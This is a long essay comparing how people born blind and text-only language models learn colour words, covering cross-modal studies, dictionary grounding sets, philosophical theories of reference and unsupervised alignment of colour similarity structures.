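The pitch scale puts red and purple at opposite ends, although they are neighbors on the color wheel. The warmth scale keeps neighboring colors fairly close but doesn't distinguish red from yellow or green from purple. A listener could keep track of the whole wheel by using two scales at once, and would need a third for lightness, but she would then be learning a code that someone had devised.

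Sighted people pair hues with pitches, but not in the order of the color wheel. Hamilton Fletcher et al. found in *Sound properties associated with equiluminant colours* that people matched low pure tones with blue and higher ones with yellow when the colors were equally light. *An extended research of crossmodal correspondence between color and sound* reports that people matched high pitch with red and yellow but low pitch with blue and orange, even though orange lies between red and yellow on the wheel.

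People born blind make some of the same matches as sighted people. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked blind and sighted people to choose tones for named colors. The two groups chose similarly except for red and green, which the blind participants did not distinguish. Red and green differ mainly in hue, so one would expect a comparison with pitch to fail roughly there.

### Is red heavier than yellow?

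A cross-modal correspondence is a regular pairing between qualities of different senses. Some are odd. For example, most people say that a boulder is sour rather than sweet, and that red is heavier than yellow.

Psychologists disagree about where such pairings come from. The sensory explanation is that the brain processes the two qualities in similar ways. For example, brighter lights and louder sounds might both make nerve cells fire faster. However, *Coloured hearing, colour music, colour organs*, a review of research on color and sound, notes that robust evidence for such shared codes is lacking. The semantic explanation is that the pairings come from associations among meanings, which people could pick up from language. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in sighted people, who both see colors and hear others talk about them.

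In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues therefore asked 46 blind people and 46 sighted people of similar age and education three questions, each with two possible answers. The blind participants had gone completely blind before the age of three and had no visual memory of color. The counts below follow from the test statistics in the paper.

| Answer | Sighted people (of 46) | Blind people (of 46) |
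|---|---|---|
| Red is heavier than yellow | 42 | 31 |
| A boulder is sour, not sweet | 32 | 38 |
| A lemon is fast, not slow | 28 | 25 |

Blind and sighted people both called red heavier more often than chance, so people can learn to associate red with heaviness without ever seeing red. But significantly fewer blind people than sighted people gave that answer. Barilari and colleagues conclude that language can establish such an association and that perception strengthens it.

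The boulder question makes this more convincing. Blind people can feel a boulder's weight and taste sourness, and they were at least as likely as sighted people to pair the two. They were less likely than sighted people to make the pairing only on the color question, where they have experience of just one of the two things being paired.

The color result could also mean that some blind people firmly associate red with heaviness and many others have no such association, rather than that all of them have a weak one. Perhaps they had heard different things about color. If 16 of the blind participants had the firm association and the other 30 guessed, about 31 would have chosen red. A single question with two possible answers is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

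*Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (2026) suggests that people may expect brightly colored objects to weigh less because English uses "light" for both qualities. A shared word is unlikely to explain the related association in Barilari and colleagues' study, because their participants answered in Italian or French, which have different everyday words for a light color and a light weight.

### How sentences about snow link white with cold

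Hauptman and colleagues accept that blind people can learn about some visual things by analogy with hearing and touch, but they hold that color has no auditory or tactile analog, which points to language as an important source of blind people's knowledge of color. The claim that there is no analog is too strong for lightness, which people regularly match with pitch, but it is much more plausible for hue. Even where a good analogy exists, a person who has never seen cannot discover it by comparing the two sensations. She has to hear about the pairing or work it out from what people say.

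Word patterns contain many of these pairings. van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, measured them by subtracting the vector for one adjective from the vector for its opposite. Suppose "hot" is (4, 1) and "cold" is (1, 4), using invented vectors of two numbers each. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives (3, −3), the direction from cold to hot. If "red" is (5, 2), its cosine with that direction is (15 − 6) / (√29 × √18), or about 0.39. If "blue" is (1, 3), its cosine is (3 − 9) / (√10 × √18), or about −0.45, so red counts as hot and blue as cold.

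The researchers compared real measurements of this kind with ratings that Saysani and colleagues had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Each participant had rated nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, soft to hard and calm to angry. When the vectors came from a collection of fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the text measure went with a rise of .68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and .46 in blind people's. These figures fell only to .58 and .37 after the researchers allowed for obvious pairs such as "green" and "unripe".

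The text predicted blind people's ratings less well than sighted people's, though one might expect the opposite if blind people relied on word patterns and sighted people relied on their eyes. The blind participants' ratings varied more, which may explain this, and there were only 12 of them. Still, the result gives no sign that blind people copy the statistics of language more closely than sighted people do.

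Fiction predicted the ratings better than a collection of web text about ten times its size. Van Paridon and colleagues think this is because novels are full of people turning blue with cold, green with jealousy and red with anger. However, among 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the text-based predictions.

The researchers then deleted sentences from the fiction to find out which ones mattered to the associations. Removing every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives made no meaningful difference. They also asked students to name things that fit both a color and an adjective, such as something red and fast. Removing the sentences that mentioned those things greatly weakened the associations, although the list had only 242 entries. Much of the link between a color and a quality thus seems to come from mentions of particular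 things that have both. A sentence about a forest white with snow can help connect white with cold even if the word "cold" is missing.

When a blind reader who has held snow learns that it is white, she can link the color to a cold she has felt. A text-only language model can rate the color the same way she does without that link, and we can't tell from her rating whether the feeling of cold influenced it.

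*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (Wang and Chuo, 2026) shows how the two sources combine in teaching. Wang and Chuo interviewed six young people who were blind from birth, some of whom could perceive a little light. For each of nine colors, they provided something to touch, something to smell and a sound. Red came with an apple and a fire engine's siren. Participants responded to the siren with only negative emotional words, and to the smell of the apple mostly with words about taste. Wang and Chuo conclude that blind people can build an understanding of color through associations across the senses. But people can't perceive red by touching an apple or hearing a siren. The siren made red alarming because someone had connected the two, and it would have made blue alarming if the researchers had paired it with blue.

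### Tests with metaphors

Metaphors are a harder test, because the listener has to apply a visual word to something nobody can see. According to one theory, people understand "a clear book" by partly reliving the experience of seeing clearly, so people born blind should have trouble with such phrases.

Minervino and colleagues found that blind students understood visual metaphors about as well as sighted students. They played short Spanish phrases to 20 blind and 20 sighted students, who chose the best of several meanings. For familiar visual metaphors, blind students chose correctly 84 percent of the time and sighted students 86 percent. To rule out remembered meanings, the researchers then tested new groups of the same size on phrases that were almost or entirely absent from Google's search results. Blind students chose correctly 72 percent of the time and sighted students 71 percent.

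These metaphors treat understanding as a kind of seeing, and none of them depends on how a particular color looks. A listener needs to know only that sight reveals detail and that obstacles block it, the kind of relations that analogies preserve. Minervino and colleagues also point out that blind people might translate the phrases into touch or space, for example by thinking of a closer look at an idea as feeling a surface slowly for bumps. The researchers doubt this would work for all the new phrases. The experiments show that blind people understand the metaphors but cannot show whether they do so through their other senses.

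Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues tested color metaphors. According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), they asked more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colorblind men to choose which of a dozen colors best matched a word. The words included emotions, school subjects, numbers and made-up words such as "gricker". The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question over 100 times.

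For any given word, between 20 and 40 percent of people in each human group chose the same color, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but its choices often differed from people's. Both people and the model linked "math" with blue, but people most often called "gricker" gray, while the model called it green. When asked for the opposite of the color of "math", people most often said pink and the model said purple. The two groups of men agreed more with each other than with the model.

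The researchers also asked for explanations, this time including professional painters. According to the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the questions mixed familiar phrases, such as "on red alert", with new ones, such as "a very pink party". People often referred to their experience of color, and painters did so most richly. The model often failed to explain new metaphors.

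In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that colorblind people would have resembled the model more closely if they had learned color metaphors only from the statistics of language. He thinks they also draw on their emotions and their experience of sound. He may be right, but colorblind people are a poor substitute for blind people. Most of them see many colors, and even those who see none can see light and dark, so their agreement with other men could come from what they see.

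Colorblindness seems to have little effect on the emotions people associate with colors. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 colorblind men and 66 men who were not colorblind which emotions they associated with 12 colors. The two groups' answers correlated at .82 when the men read the colors' names and .80 when they saw colored patches.

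GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and later models come closer to people. For *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly it associated each of 71 colors with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". They gave it each color as a hex code, six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue light. The model's ratings correlated with people's at .73 on average, while the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at .93. The model did no worse on abstract concepts than on concrete ones once the researchers accounted for how sharply each concept favored particular colors.

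GPT-4 may have learned some of this from images. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared two small, closely matched versions of the model Qwen-3, one that took in only language and one that also took in images. The language-only version reached .39 and the other .50, so images seem to help, at least in small models.

Web pages contain hex codes, which specify each color as three numbers, alongside ordinary writing about the things the codes color. A blind person rarely gets such codes from conversation. A text-only model could in principle use them to learn where hues lie in relation to one another, without comparing them to heat or sound. Because each code has three numbers, the model could avoid the problem of fitting the circle of hues onto a line.

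### What a text-only model can take from a comparison

A text-only model can generate text comparing scarlet to the sound of a trumpet because both are bold and hard to ignore. A blind person has heard a trumpet, but the model has experienced neither the color nor the sound.

This difference may matter less for knowledge of color than critics suppose. An analogy between color and another sense conveys order and contrast, and text records these too, such as that a shout is louder than a whisper and boiling water is hotter than a bath. A model that has learned these orderings can match them with light and dark and draw the same conclusions as a blind person.

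A blind person can use her other senses to understand some of what people say about color. When a friend compares scarlet to a trumpet, she can remember being startled by one. Locke was right that this does not tell her how scarlet looks, but being startled may resemble the way scarlet grabs a sighted person's attention. A model that has never heard or seen anything has no such memory to use. Her advantage over the model is largest for qualities that several senses share, such as intensity, and smallest for hue.

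A model that takes in sound does not automatically link sounds to shapes as people do. Most people match the made-up word "bouba" with a round shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested models that take in both sound and images, and the three with downloadable weights did not reliably match heard words to shapes, though they rated the shapes alone almost exactly as people did.

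Made-up words could also better test what blind people's other senses contribute. A word like "gricker" sounds harsh to anyone who hears it, but a text-only model gets just the letters. If people born blind chose gray for it, as sighted people do, while text-only models as capable as today's best kept choosing green, hearing would be a likely reason for the difference.

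## How many words must be tied to experience before the rest can be defined

A blind person can learn something from hearing that scarlet is like a trumpet because she already knows what a trumpet sounds like. Definitions likewise help only a listener who understands the defining words. We can therefore use a dictionary to count how many words a learner must know from experience before definitions can supply all the others. This count provides critics of the blindness comparison with their most exact reason for thinking that having some grounding differs in kind from having none.

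### A dictionary with six words

Suppose that a language has only six words, and that its dictionary defines them like this:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| hot | not cold |
| cold | not hot |
| fire | hot and red |
| red | looks like fire |
| ice | cold |
| ember | red and hot |

The dictionary becomes a graph when each word is a dot and an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it helps define. "Fire" gets one arrow from "hot" and one from "red". The graph leaves out "not" and "and" because it includes only words that name things, qualities or actions. It also leaves out "looks like" to keep the example small.

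A learner who knows none of the six words looks up "hot" and finds a definition that uses "cold", but the definition of "cold" uses "hot". "Fire" and "red" are circular in the same way. Suppose she has learned "hot" by touching things and "fire" by sitting near one. She can then work out "cold" from "hot" and "red" from "fire". She now knows every word used to define "ice" and "ember", so she can learn those too.

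A grounding set is a set of words from which a learner can reach all the others by definition, and a minimal grounding set is one with as few words as possible. In this dictionary it has two words, because the two circles have no word in common and the learner needs a way into each. She could start with "hot" or "cold" from one circle and "fire" or "red" from the other, so there are four minimal grounding sets. Knowing two words is not enough if they are the wrong ones:

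| Known from experience | Reached by definition | Total known |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| ember | none | 1 |
| ice, ember | none | 2 |
| hot | cold, ice | 3 |
| hot, fire | cold, red, ice, ember | 6 |

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that the same rule holds for any dictionary that defines all its words. A set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. If the learner knows no word in some circle, every word in it depends on another she doesn't know, so she can't learn any of them. If she knows a word in every circle, at least one unknown word must have a definition that uses only known words. Otherwise, every unknown word would depend on another unknown word, and in a finite dictionary some of them would form a circle, which is ruled out because she knows a word in every circle. Once she learns the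 word with that definition, the same reasoning applies to the remaining words, so she can learn them all.

### Counting the words in real dictionaries

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues applied this method to four English dictionaries. They began with two learners' dictionaries, Cambridge and Longman, which are supposed to define everything with 2,000 common words. Neither kept to that limit, so the researchers worked backward from the definitions to find how few words would be enough.

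The researchers first removed every word that no definition used. They repeated this step with the remaining words and their definitions until they could remove no more. They call the words that remain the kernel. In the six-word dictionary, they would remove "ice" and "ember", and the other four words would be the kernel. They then used an optimization program to search the kernel for the smallest grounding set.

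| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words analyzed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Minimal grounding set | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

The minimal grounding sets contain between 1.3 and 1.5 percent of the words analyzed. For the two larger dictionaries, these figures are for sets that several days of computing had made nearly as small as possible. The share is higher in very small dictionaries. Those from an online definition game averaged 182 words and needed about 33 of them to define the rest.

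Each dictionary has a huge number of minimal grounding sets, all the same size but with different words. The researchers calculated about 20 for each of the two learners' dictionaries. Each of these sets contained words from both a large central part of the kernel, where definitions lead from any word to any other, and the small groups of words around it. People tend to learn the central words earlier and use them more often than the dictionary's other words, though the differences are not very big.

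A later post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (Harnad, 2025), puts the minimum at as few as 1,000 words, among those that children learn earliest. The data support the claim about early learning only loosely. Words in minimal grounding sets that came from the small outer groups were typically learned later than other words in those groups. Those that came from the central part were less concrete than other central words, so they don't look like names for things a parent would point to. The calculation finds words that would be enough to define the rest, which may not be the words people start with.

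It also simplifies definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order. In the six-word dictionary, "hot" and "ice" each have a single arrow from "cold", so the graph represents "not cold" and "cold" as the same definition. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) raises the related problem of how a program can tell which meaning of a word is used in a definition. A real learner would probably need more words than estimated, but the argument about language models only requires the number to be more than zero.

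### Losing one sense and losing all of them

A blind learner can ground "hot" by touch, and "fire" by its heat, its crackling and the smell of smoke. She can't ground "red" by looking, but she can learn it from a definition that uses "fire". A sighted learner might instead ground "red" by sight and use it to define "fire". Harnad remarks in his blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that people don't all need the same minimal grounding set.

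The 2008 proof implies that a person can learn all the words she cannot ground directly from definitions, unless some circle of definitions consists entirely of such words. If a dictionary defined "red" as "like scarlet" and "scarlet" as "a kind of red", a blind learner would be stuck on both, however many other words she knew. The figures from real dictionaries don't show whether English has such circles, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compared words by frequency, concreteness and the age at which people learn them, not by the sense they depend on.

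For a system with no channels, every word is crossed out, including all the words in every circle. It cannot learn "ice" or "ember" from their definitions either, because those lead back to the circles. A learner with no channels therefore loses every word, whereas blindness alone may remove a few or none, depending on the definitions.

Whether a learner has any grounded words matters less, though, than whether they have enough of the right ones to define the rest. Somebody who could ground only "ember" would be hardly better off than somebody who could ground nothing, but people born blind clearly have enough grounded words to learn the others.

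Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think that definitions can convey anything except a new sensation, which is a problem for the example of "red". English speakers who know glee from experience can learn "Schadenfreude" from the definition "glee at another's misfortune". But according to Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, one has to see the color to know what "ochre" refers to. If they are right, a blind learner does not get the full meaning of "red" from "looks like fire". She learns that it is the color fire has, but "looks" refers to a kind of experience she has never had. The graph doesn't show this because it leaves out "looks like".

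### Why Harnad thinks a model cannot borrow grounding

In *Language Writ Large*, which takes the form of a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad denies that a language model's words have even borrowed grounding. He argues that a learner may trace a word back through several definitions but must eventually reach words she learned by dealing with the things themselves. A language model has no such words to connect a definition to.

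The model can still help a person ground new words through definitions. In his 2025 post, Harnad explains that the words in a definition have to be grounded for the learner but not for the source. A child who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a chatbot or a printed encyclopedia, even though neither understands anything.

He wrote the post in response to a paper by Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, and he agrees with them that language models are parasitic on human knowledge. He says people who learn from definitions are not parasitic, because they build on a base of their own. He thinks models cheat by matching patterns across an enormous amount of text written by people who have grounding. To change his mind, it would take a robot that can learn by trial and error to recognize things and do the right thing with them, not just a camera.

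In *Vector Grounding?*, an anonymous correspondent suggests that language models are grounded through other people's experience, just as a blind person's knowledge of the visual world comes from what sighted people tell her. Harnad replies that a blind person grounds what she hears in her own experience, not in the sighted speaker's. He says the same of Mary, the imaginary color scientist, in *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023). Mary sees black, white and gray, so she has grounded the words she uses to explain color.

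A blind person who is told that embers are red and hot can find one in a fireplace by holding her hand above the ashes. A text-only model given the same sentence can rephrase it and draw conclusions from it, but has no way to find an ember.

### Learning from use instead of definitions

One reply to Harnad is that language models learn from how people use words, not from definitions, and don't have to know one word before learning the next. The program that placed red near orange by counting neighboring words did not need to understand any of those words first. The proof about circles concerns a learner who looks words up, so it doesn't limit what a program can learn from use.

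This is right as a point about knowledge. Models answer questions about fire and ice well, which they couldn't do if circles of definitions prevented them from learning. Harnad doesn't deny this. He says ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, and he suggests they come partly from regularities in language that are visible only in very large amounts of text. But he thinks of grounding as a connection between words and things, and in his view, learning how words go together doesn't create that connection, whether the learner uses a dictionary or a whole literature.

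The mathematics of dictionaries shows that a learner may need surprisingly few grounded words to define the rest, but it does not by itself show that a language model's words are about nothing. To conclude that, Harnad also has to assume that a word can be connected to the world only through its user's own ability to recognize and handle things, or through other words connected in that way. Philosophers who think that models' words can refer reject this assumption.

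### Reference through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's reference depends on its history and requires very little of the person using the word. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says he proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, although the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would not refer to anyone.

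Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Common nouns can work the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen repeat Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different liquid fills its lakes and falls as rain. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because each community had used the word for the liquid around it. Reference can also depend on deference to other speakers, as in Putnam's example of elms and beeches.

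Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the text that models are trained on. People wrote the name "Peano" to talk about Peano, and the name has that history whether or not its next user knows it. A model's words can therefore refer even though the model is isolated from the world. Whether they do depends on if the model counts as a member of the community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

Mandelkern and Linzen consider two reasons for excluding a model from the community of speakers. Perhaps members must be able to draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. Models should be able to meet this requirement, since it concerns connections between words. Or perhaps members must intend to use words as the rest of the community does. This can't require explicit thoughts about reference, because young children refer to things without them. It might require an implicit intention,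 and whether a model can have one depends on whether intending requires something like consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about whether a model's words refer to things, not about whether the model itself refers to things by using them.

Their main examples have the same weakness as the argument from blindness, because they concern people who lack contact with only one thing. Luke has had no contact with Peano, but he has met other people and tied thousands of other words to experience.

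Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. Izzy somehow learns to use the screen well enough to write that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that he has referred to Peano, and most people probably would. But unlike a text-only model, Izzy has some bodily feeling. He has a heartbeat and presumably gets hungry, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we naturally suppose that he wants to leave. People may judge that his words refer because they are imagining a human being with feelings and wishes.

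### Carrying information and being selected for it

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things, without first deciding whether it belongs to a community. They set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, because carrying that information was useful.

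Smoke meets only the first condition, because it carries information about fire but wasn't selected for doing so. Some nerve cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges, because they respond to edges and evolution favored them for it. The second condition also explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke without fire has not failed at anything, but a cell that responds when there is no edge has failed to do what it was selected for.

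The word "ember" shows how a text-only model might meet both conditions. People who had seen and felt embers wrote about them, so their writing depends partly on what embers are like. A model trained on that writing can form internal states that carry some information about embers. The chain from embers to the model is long, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people can think about enriched uranium even though only a long chain of testimony connects them to it.

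Selection could come from further training on people's judgments of the model's answers, which aims partly to make those answers more accurate. Suppose an internal state makes the model more likely to say that embers burn skin. If the training strengthens that state because the answer is true, the state has been selected for carrying information about embers. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough without further training. Their best example is a model that is trained to predict legal moves in a board game and learns to track the positions on the board because this helps it predict the next move.

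They also object to Harnad's account of direct grounding. In the 2023 version of their paper, they argue that linking the word "horse" to sensory images of horses only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain why the images are about horses. They imagine a program trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have sensed and done. The program would connect words with sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's contact with the world.

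Harnad, who says he only skimmed the paper, replies in *Vector Grounding?* that what matters is the ability to recognize and handle the things a word refers to. This partly answers the objection, since being able to pick out a horse is a relation to horses and not just to images of them. But he does not explain why only such an ability could connect a word to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead require a certain kind of history, which a text-only model could have without that ability.

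Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for text-only models also has weaknesses. Their comparison with uranium has the same problem as the example of Luke, since people who have never handled uranium have handled other metals and felt heat. They acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from living things. Another difficulty is that human judges reward answers they believe to be true. If the judges all share a false belief about embers, training will reward the model for repeating it, so one could argue that the model's internal states represent what people think about embers rather than embers themselves.

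Wojciech Kryszak raises another objection in a comment on the 2026 post. Engineers also choose the internal states of a simple controller, such as an oven thermostat, because those states guide successful behavior. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the thermostat represents temperature, since they say that representing something does not require a mind or understanding. But then showing that a language model represents embers shows little about the model. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

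### A blind person's "red" and deference

These replies make a good case that a text-only model's words could refer to things. Luke's example also shows that definitions cannot fully explain reference, even for people. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits the only description he has, it would refer to Gödel.

Definitions also can't fully explain what a blind person means by color words. The participant who thought that polar bears were black was wrong about polar bears, but still meant black by "black". Nothing the participant could touch or hear would have settled which things are black. What counts as black depends partly on sighted speakers, to whom blind people defer. A blind person therefore grounds some of her understanding of "red" in her own experience of heat and fire, and relies on her community for the rest.

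This is a problem for Harnad's answer to the comparison. He says that blind people ground what they hear in their own experience, but they have no experience of how a color looks. If deference can fill the gap for "red", he needs to explain why it couldn't do the same for every word. He could say that people learn to defer by living among others, and that a blind person can do it because she already understands what people are and what it means to ask them a question. This is reasonable but hard to test, because everyone known to defer has a body and has grounded many words. The only speakers without either are language models, and whether they can defer is in dispute.

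Even if a model's words refer, the model may not grasp what they describe. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, reference is easy to achieve, so Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. A model's word "dread" might refer to dread in the same way, even if the model has no idea what dread is like. Neither Mandelkern and Linzen nor Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that reference guarantees this kind of understanding.

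If their replies succeed, a text-only model might be able to use "hot", "fire" and "dread" to refer to things only other people have experienced, as a blind person does with "red". But when a blind person is told that red is the color of fire, she at least knows what it is like to sit beside a fire, while the model has no sensory or bodily experience to draw on.

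## Whether relations among words are enough without any anchor

The philosophers who think a model's words can refer rely on something besides the text, such as a community of speakers or a history of training, but a model may not need it. Text-trained models place words for similar colors near one another, so the arrangement of their vectors partly matches the arrangement of the colors. If there were only one way to pair the words with the colors so that the two arrangements matched, the relations among the words might determine which word names which color.

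An anchor is a word whose referent does not depend on its relations to other words. "Hot" is an anchor for a person who has touched hot things, but a text-only model has no anchors of this kind.

### Four hues on a circle

Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie at equal distances around a circle. Each hue is one step from its two neighbors and two steps from the hue opposite. A learner knows the four words and the distances between them, and has to work out which word names which hue. There are 24 ways to pair the words with the hues, and eight of them keep every distance the same:

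| "Red" names | "Yellow" names | "Green" names | "Blue" names |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | green | blue |
| red | blue | green | yellow |
| yellow | green | blue | red |
| yellow | red | blue | green |
| green | blue | red | yellow |
| green | yellow | red | blue |
| blue | red | yellow | green |
| blue | green | yellow | red |

Only the top row is right, but the learner can't tell that from the distances. If she learns that "red" names red, two rows remain, which differ only in that "yellow" and "blue" are swapped. If she also learns that "blue" names blue, only the top row remains. Learning what "green" names instead would not have helped, because green is opposite red in both rows. As with the dictionary, it matters which words she starts from.

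A blind person may be able to anchor the words "red" and "blue" through warmth and cold. If people tell her that red is the color of glowing coals and blue the color of a cold, clear sea, she can tie each word to something she can feel for herself. She then can't swap the two words without contradicting what she has felt. A text-only model may have read the same sentences, but it has only the relations of "hot" and "cold" to other words, so adding them gives it more relations without tying any of them to the world.

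In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how much a text-only model can learn from a few examples. They showed GPT-3 about 60 color names, each with a code for its amounts of red, green and blue light. Most of the examples came from one region of the color space, such as the shades of red. They then gave the model codes from other regions and asked for the names. GPT-3 got 23 percent right, counting partly correct names.

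Patel and Pavlick repeated the test after rotating the whole color space, so that the names went with the wrong codes but the relations among the colors stayed the same. GPT-3 did almost as well, scoring 21 percent. When they assigned names to codes at random, it scored 11 percent. They compare this to being lost in the woods. If somebody points east and tells you it is north, you will conclude that west is south. GPT-3 used the relations among colors to extend the examples to new cases, but it extended false examples about as readily as true ones, so the pattern's orientation came from the examples rather than the relations.

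### Irregular patterns and the search for a match

The evenly spaced circle is an unusually hard case. Suppose the distances around the circle are 3 from red to yellow, 4 from yellow to green, 5 from green to blue and 6 from blue back to red. Red and green are 7 apart, and yellow and blue are 9 apart. All six distances differ, so only the correct pairing preserves them. For example, red is the only hue whose distances to the others are 3, 6 and 7.

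Real measurements never agree perfectly, so researchers look for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. One method, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, chooses a matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² × Γ(i, k) × Γ(j, l)

D(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in one set, D′(k, l) is the distance between items k and l in the other, and Γ(i, k) is the weight the matching gives to pairing i with k. The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If each item has exactly one partner, the formula equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared differences between each distance in one set and the distance between the partners in the other.

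In the irregular example, the correct pairing has a mismatch of 0. Swapping yellow and blue changes four distances, by 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the mismatch is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. Swapping red and green changes four distances by only 1 each, for a mismatch of 4. On the evenly spaced circle, both swaps would have had a mismatch of 0. The irregular spacing therefore identifies the correct pairing, but if the measured distances were slightly wrong, swapping red and green could give a lower mismatch than the correct pairing.

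### Matching people's colors with a model's

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, applied the method to 93 colors. They had 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green colorblindness rate how different the two colors in a pair looked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes. The alignment program received two tables of ratings at a time, without labels showing which color in one table corresponded to which in the other. The researchers ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points, kept the result with the smallest mismatch, and only then used the labels to count the correct matches.

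| Compared with people who have typical color vision | Rank correlation | Colors matched correctly, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 |
| Distances in CIELAB | .71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 |
| Distances between red, green and blue values | .60 | 5 |
| Colorblind people | .57 | 7 |

Guessing would match about one color. GPT-4's result is strong evidence that people's color similarities are irregular enough for a program to match nearly all the colors without an anchor. But matching can easily fail. The CIELAB similarities correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4's did, yet the program matched only four colors with them.

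These results are weaker evidence of what text alone can do, because GPT-4 may have learned partly from images, as Kawakita and colleagues note. GPT-3.5, which had not, matched only 11 colors, though its errors tended to be similar colors. Both models also received hex codes, which are already measurements of color, instead of words such as "crimson". The models did more than subtract one code from another, because distances between the codes' values matched only five colors. But a test of whether color words can be matched to colors through their relations alone would have to give the models words instead of codes.

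A colorblind man who says "green" is still talking about green, even though the program could not align colorblind people's judgments of color similarity with those of other people. This is a problem for the view that reference depends on such a match.

### Matching larger vocabularies with images and sounds

Color words are only a small part of a vocabulary, and a word might be easier to identify from its relations to thousands of other words. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) propose that each concept has a "unique signature" in its relations to the others. Things that occur together in the world tend to occur together in both pictures and sentences, so the signature of "rabbit" in text should resemble the signature of rabbits in photographs.

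They built one set of vectors from text, one from objects that appeared together in about 9 million labeled images, and one from sounds that occurred together in about 2 million short recordings. They then generated pairings of words and images with known numbers of errors and checked whether the more accurate pairings also fitted better. The correlation between fit and accuracy was .16 with 10 concepts, .67 with 30, .96 with 100 and .98 with 300. A larger vocabulary makes the problem easier because each concept has more relations that distinguish it.

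Fit rules out absurd pairings better than subtly wrong ones. Exchanging two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the fit by 0.16 percent on average, while exchanging concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31 percent. Some wrong pairings even fitted better than the correct one. Roads and Love point out that concepts equally similar to all the others cannot be matched, which is a more extreme version of the problem with the four hues.

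Text could be matched with sound as well as with images, and a blind person has both language and hearing. Roads and Love cite blind people's knowledge of visual things as a sign that people may link what they learn from different sources in this way. Their own calculations measured how well given pairings fitted. They don't show that anyone links sources this way, and they leave open how a learner could search the enormous number of possible pairings.

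Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) carried out the search in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. For each kind of thing, such as cats or airplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for several descriptions. With ten kinds of things, their best combinations of models matched 80 percent correctly on one set of images and 100 percent on another, where guessing would give 10 percent.

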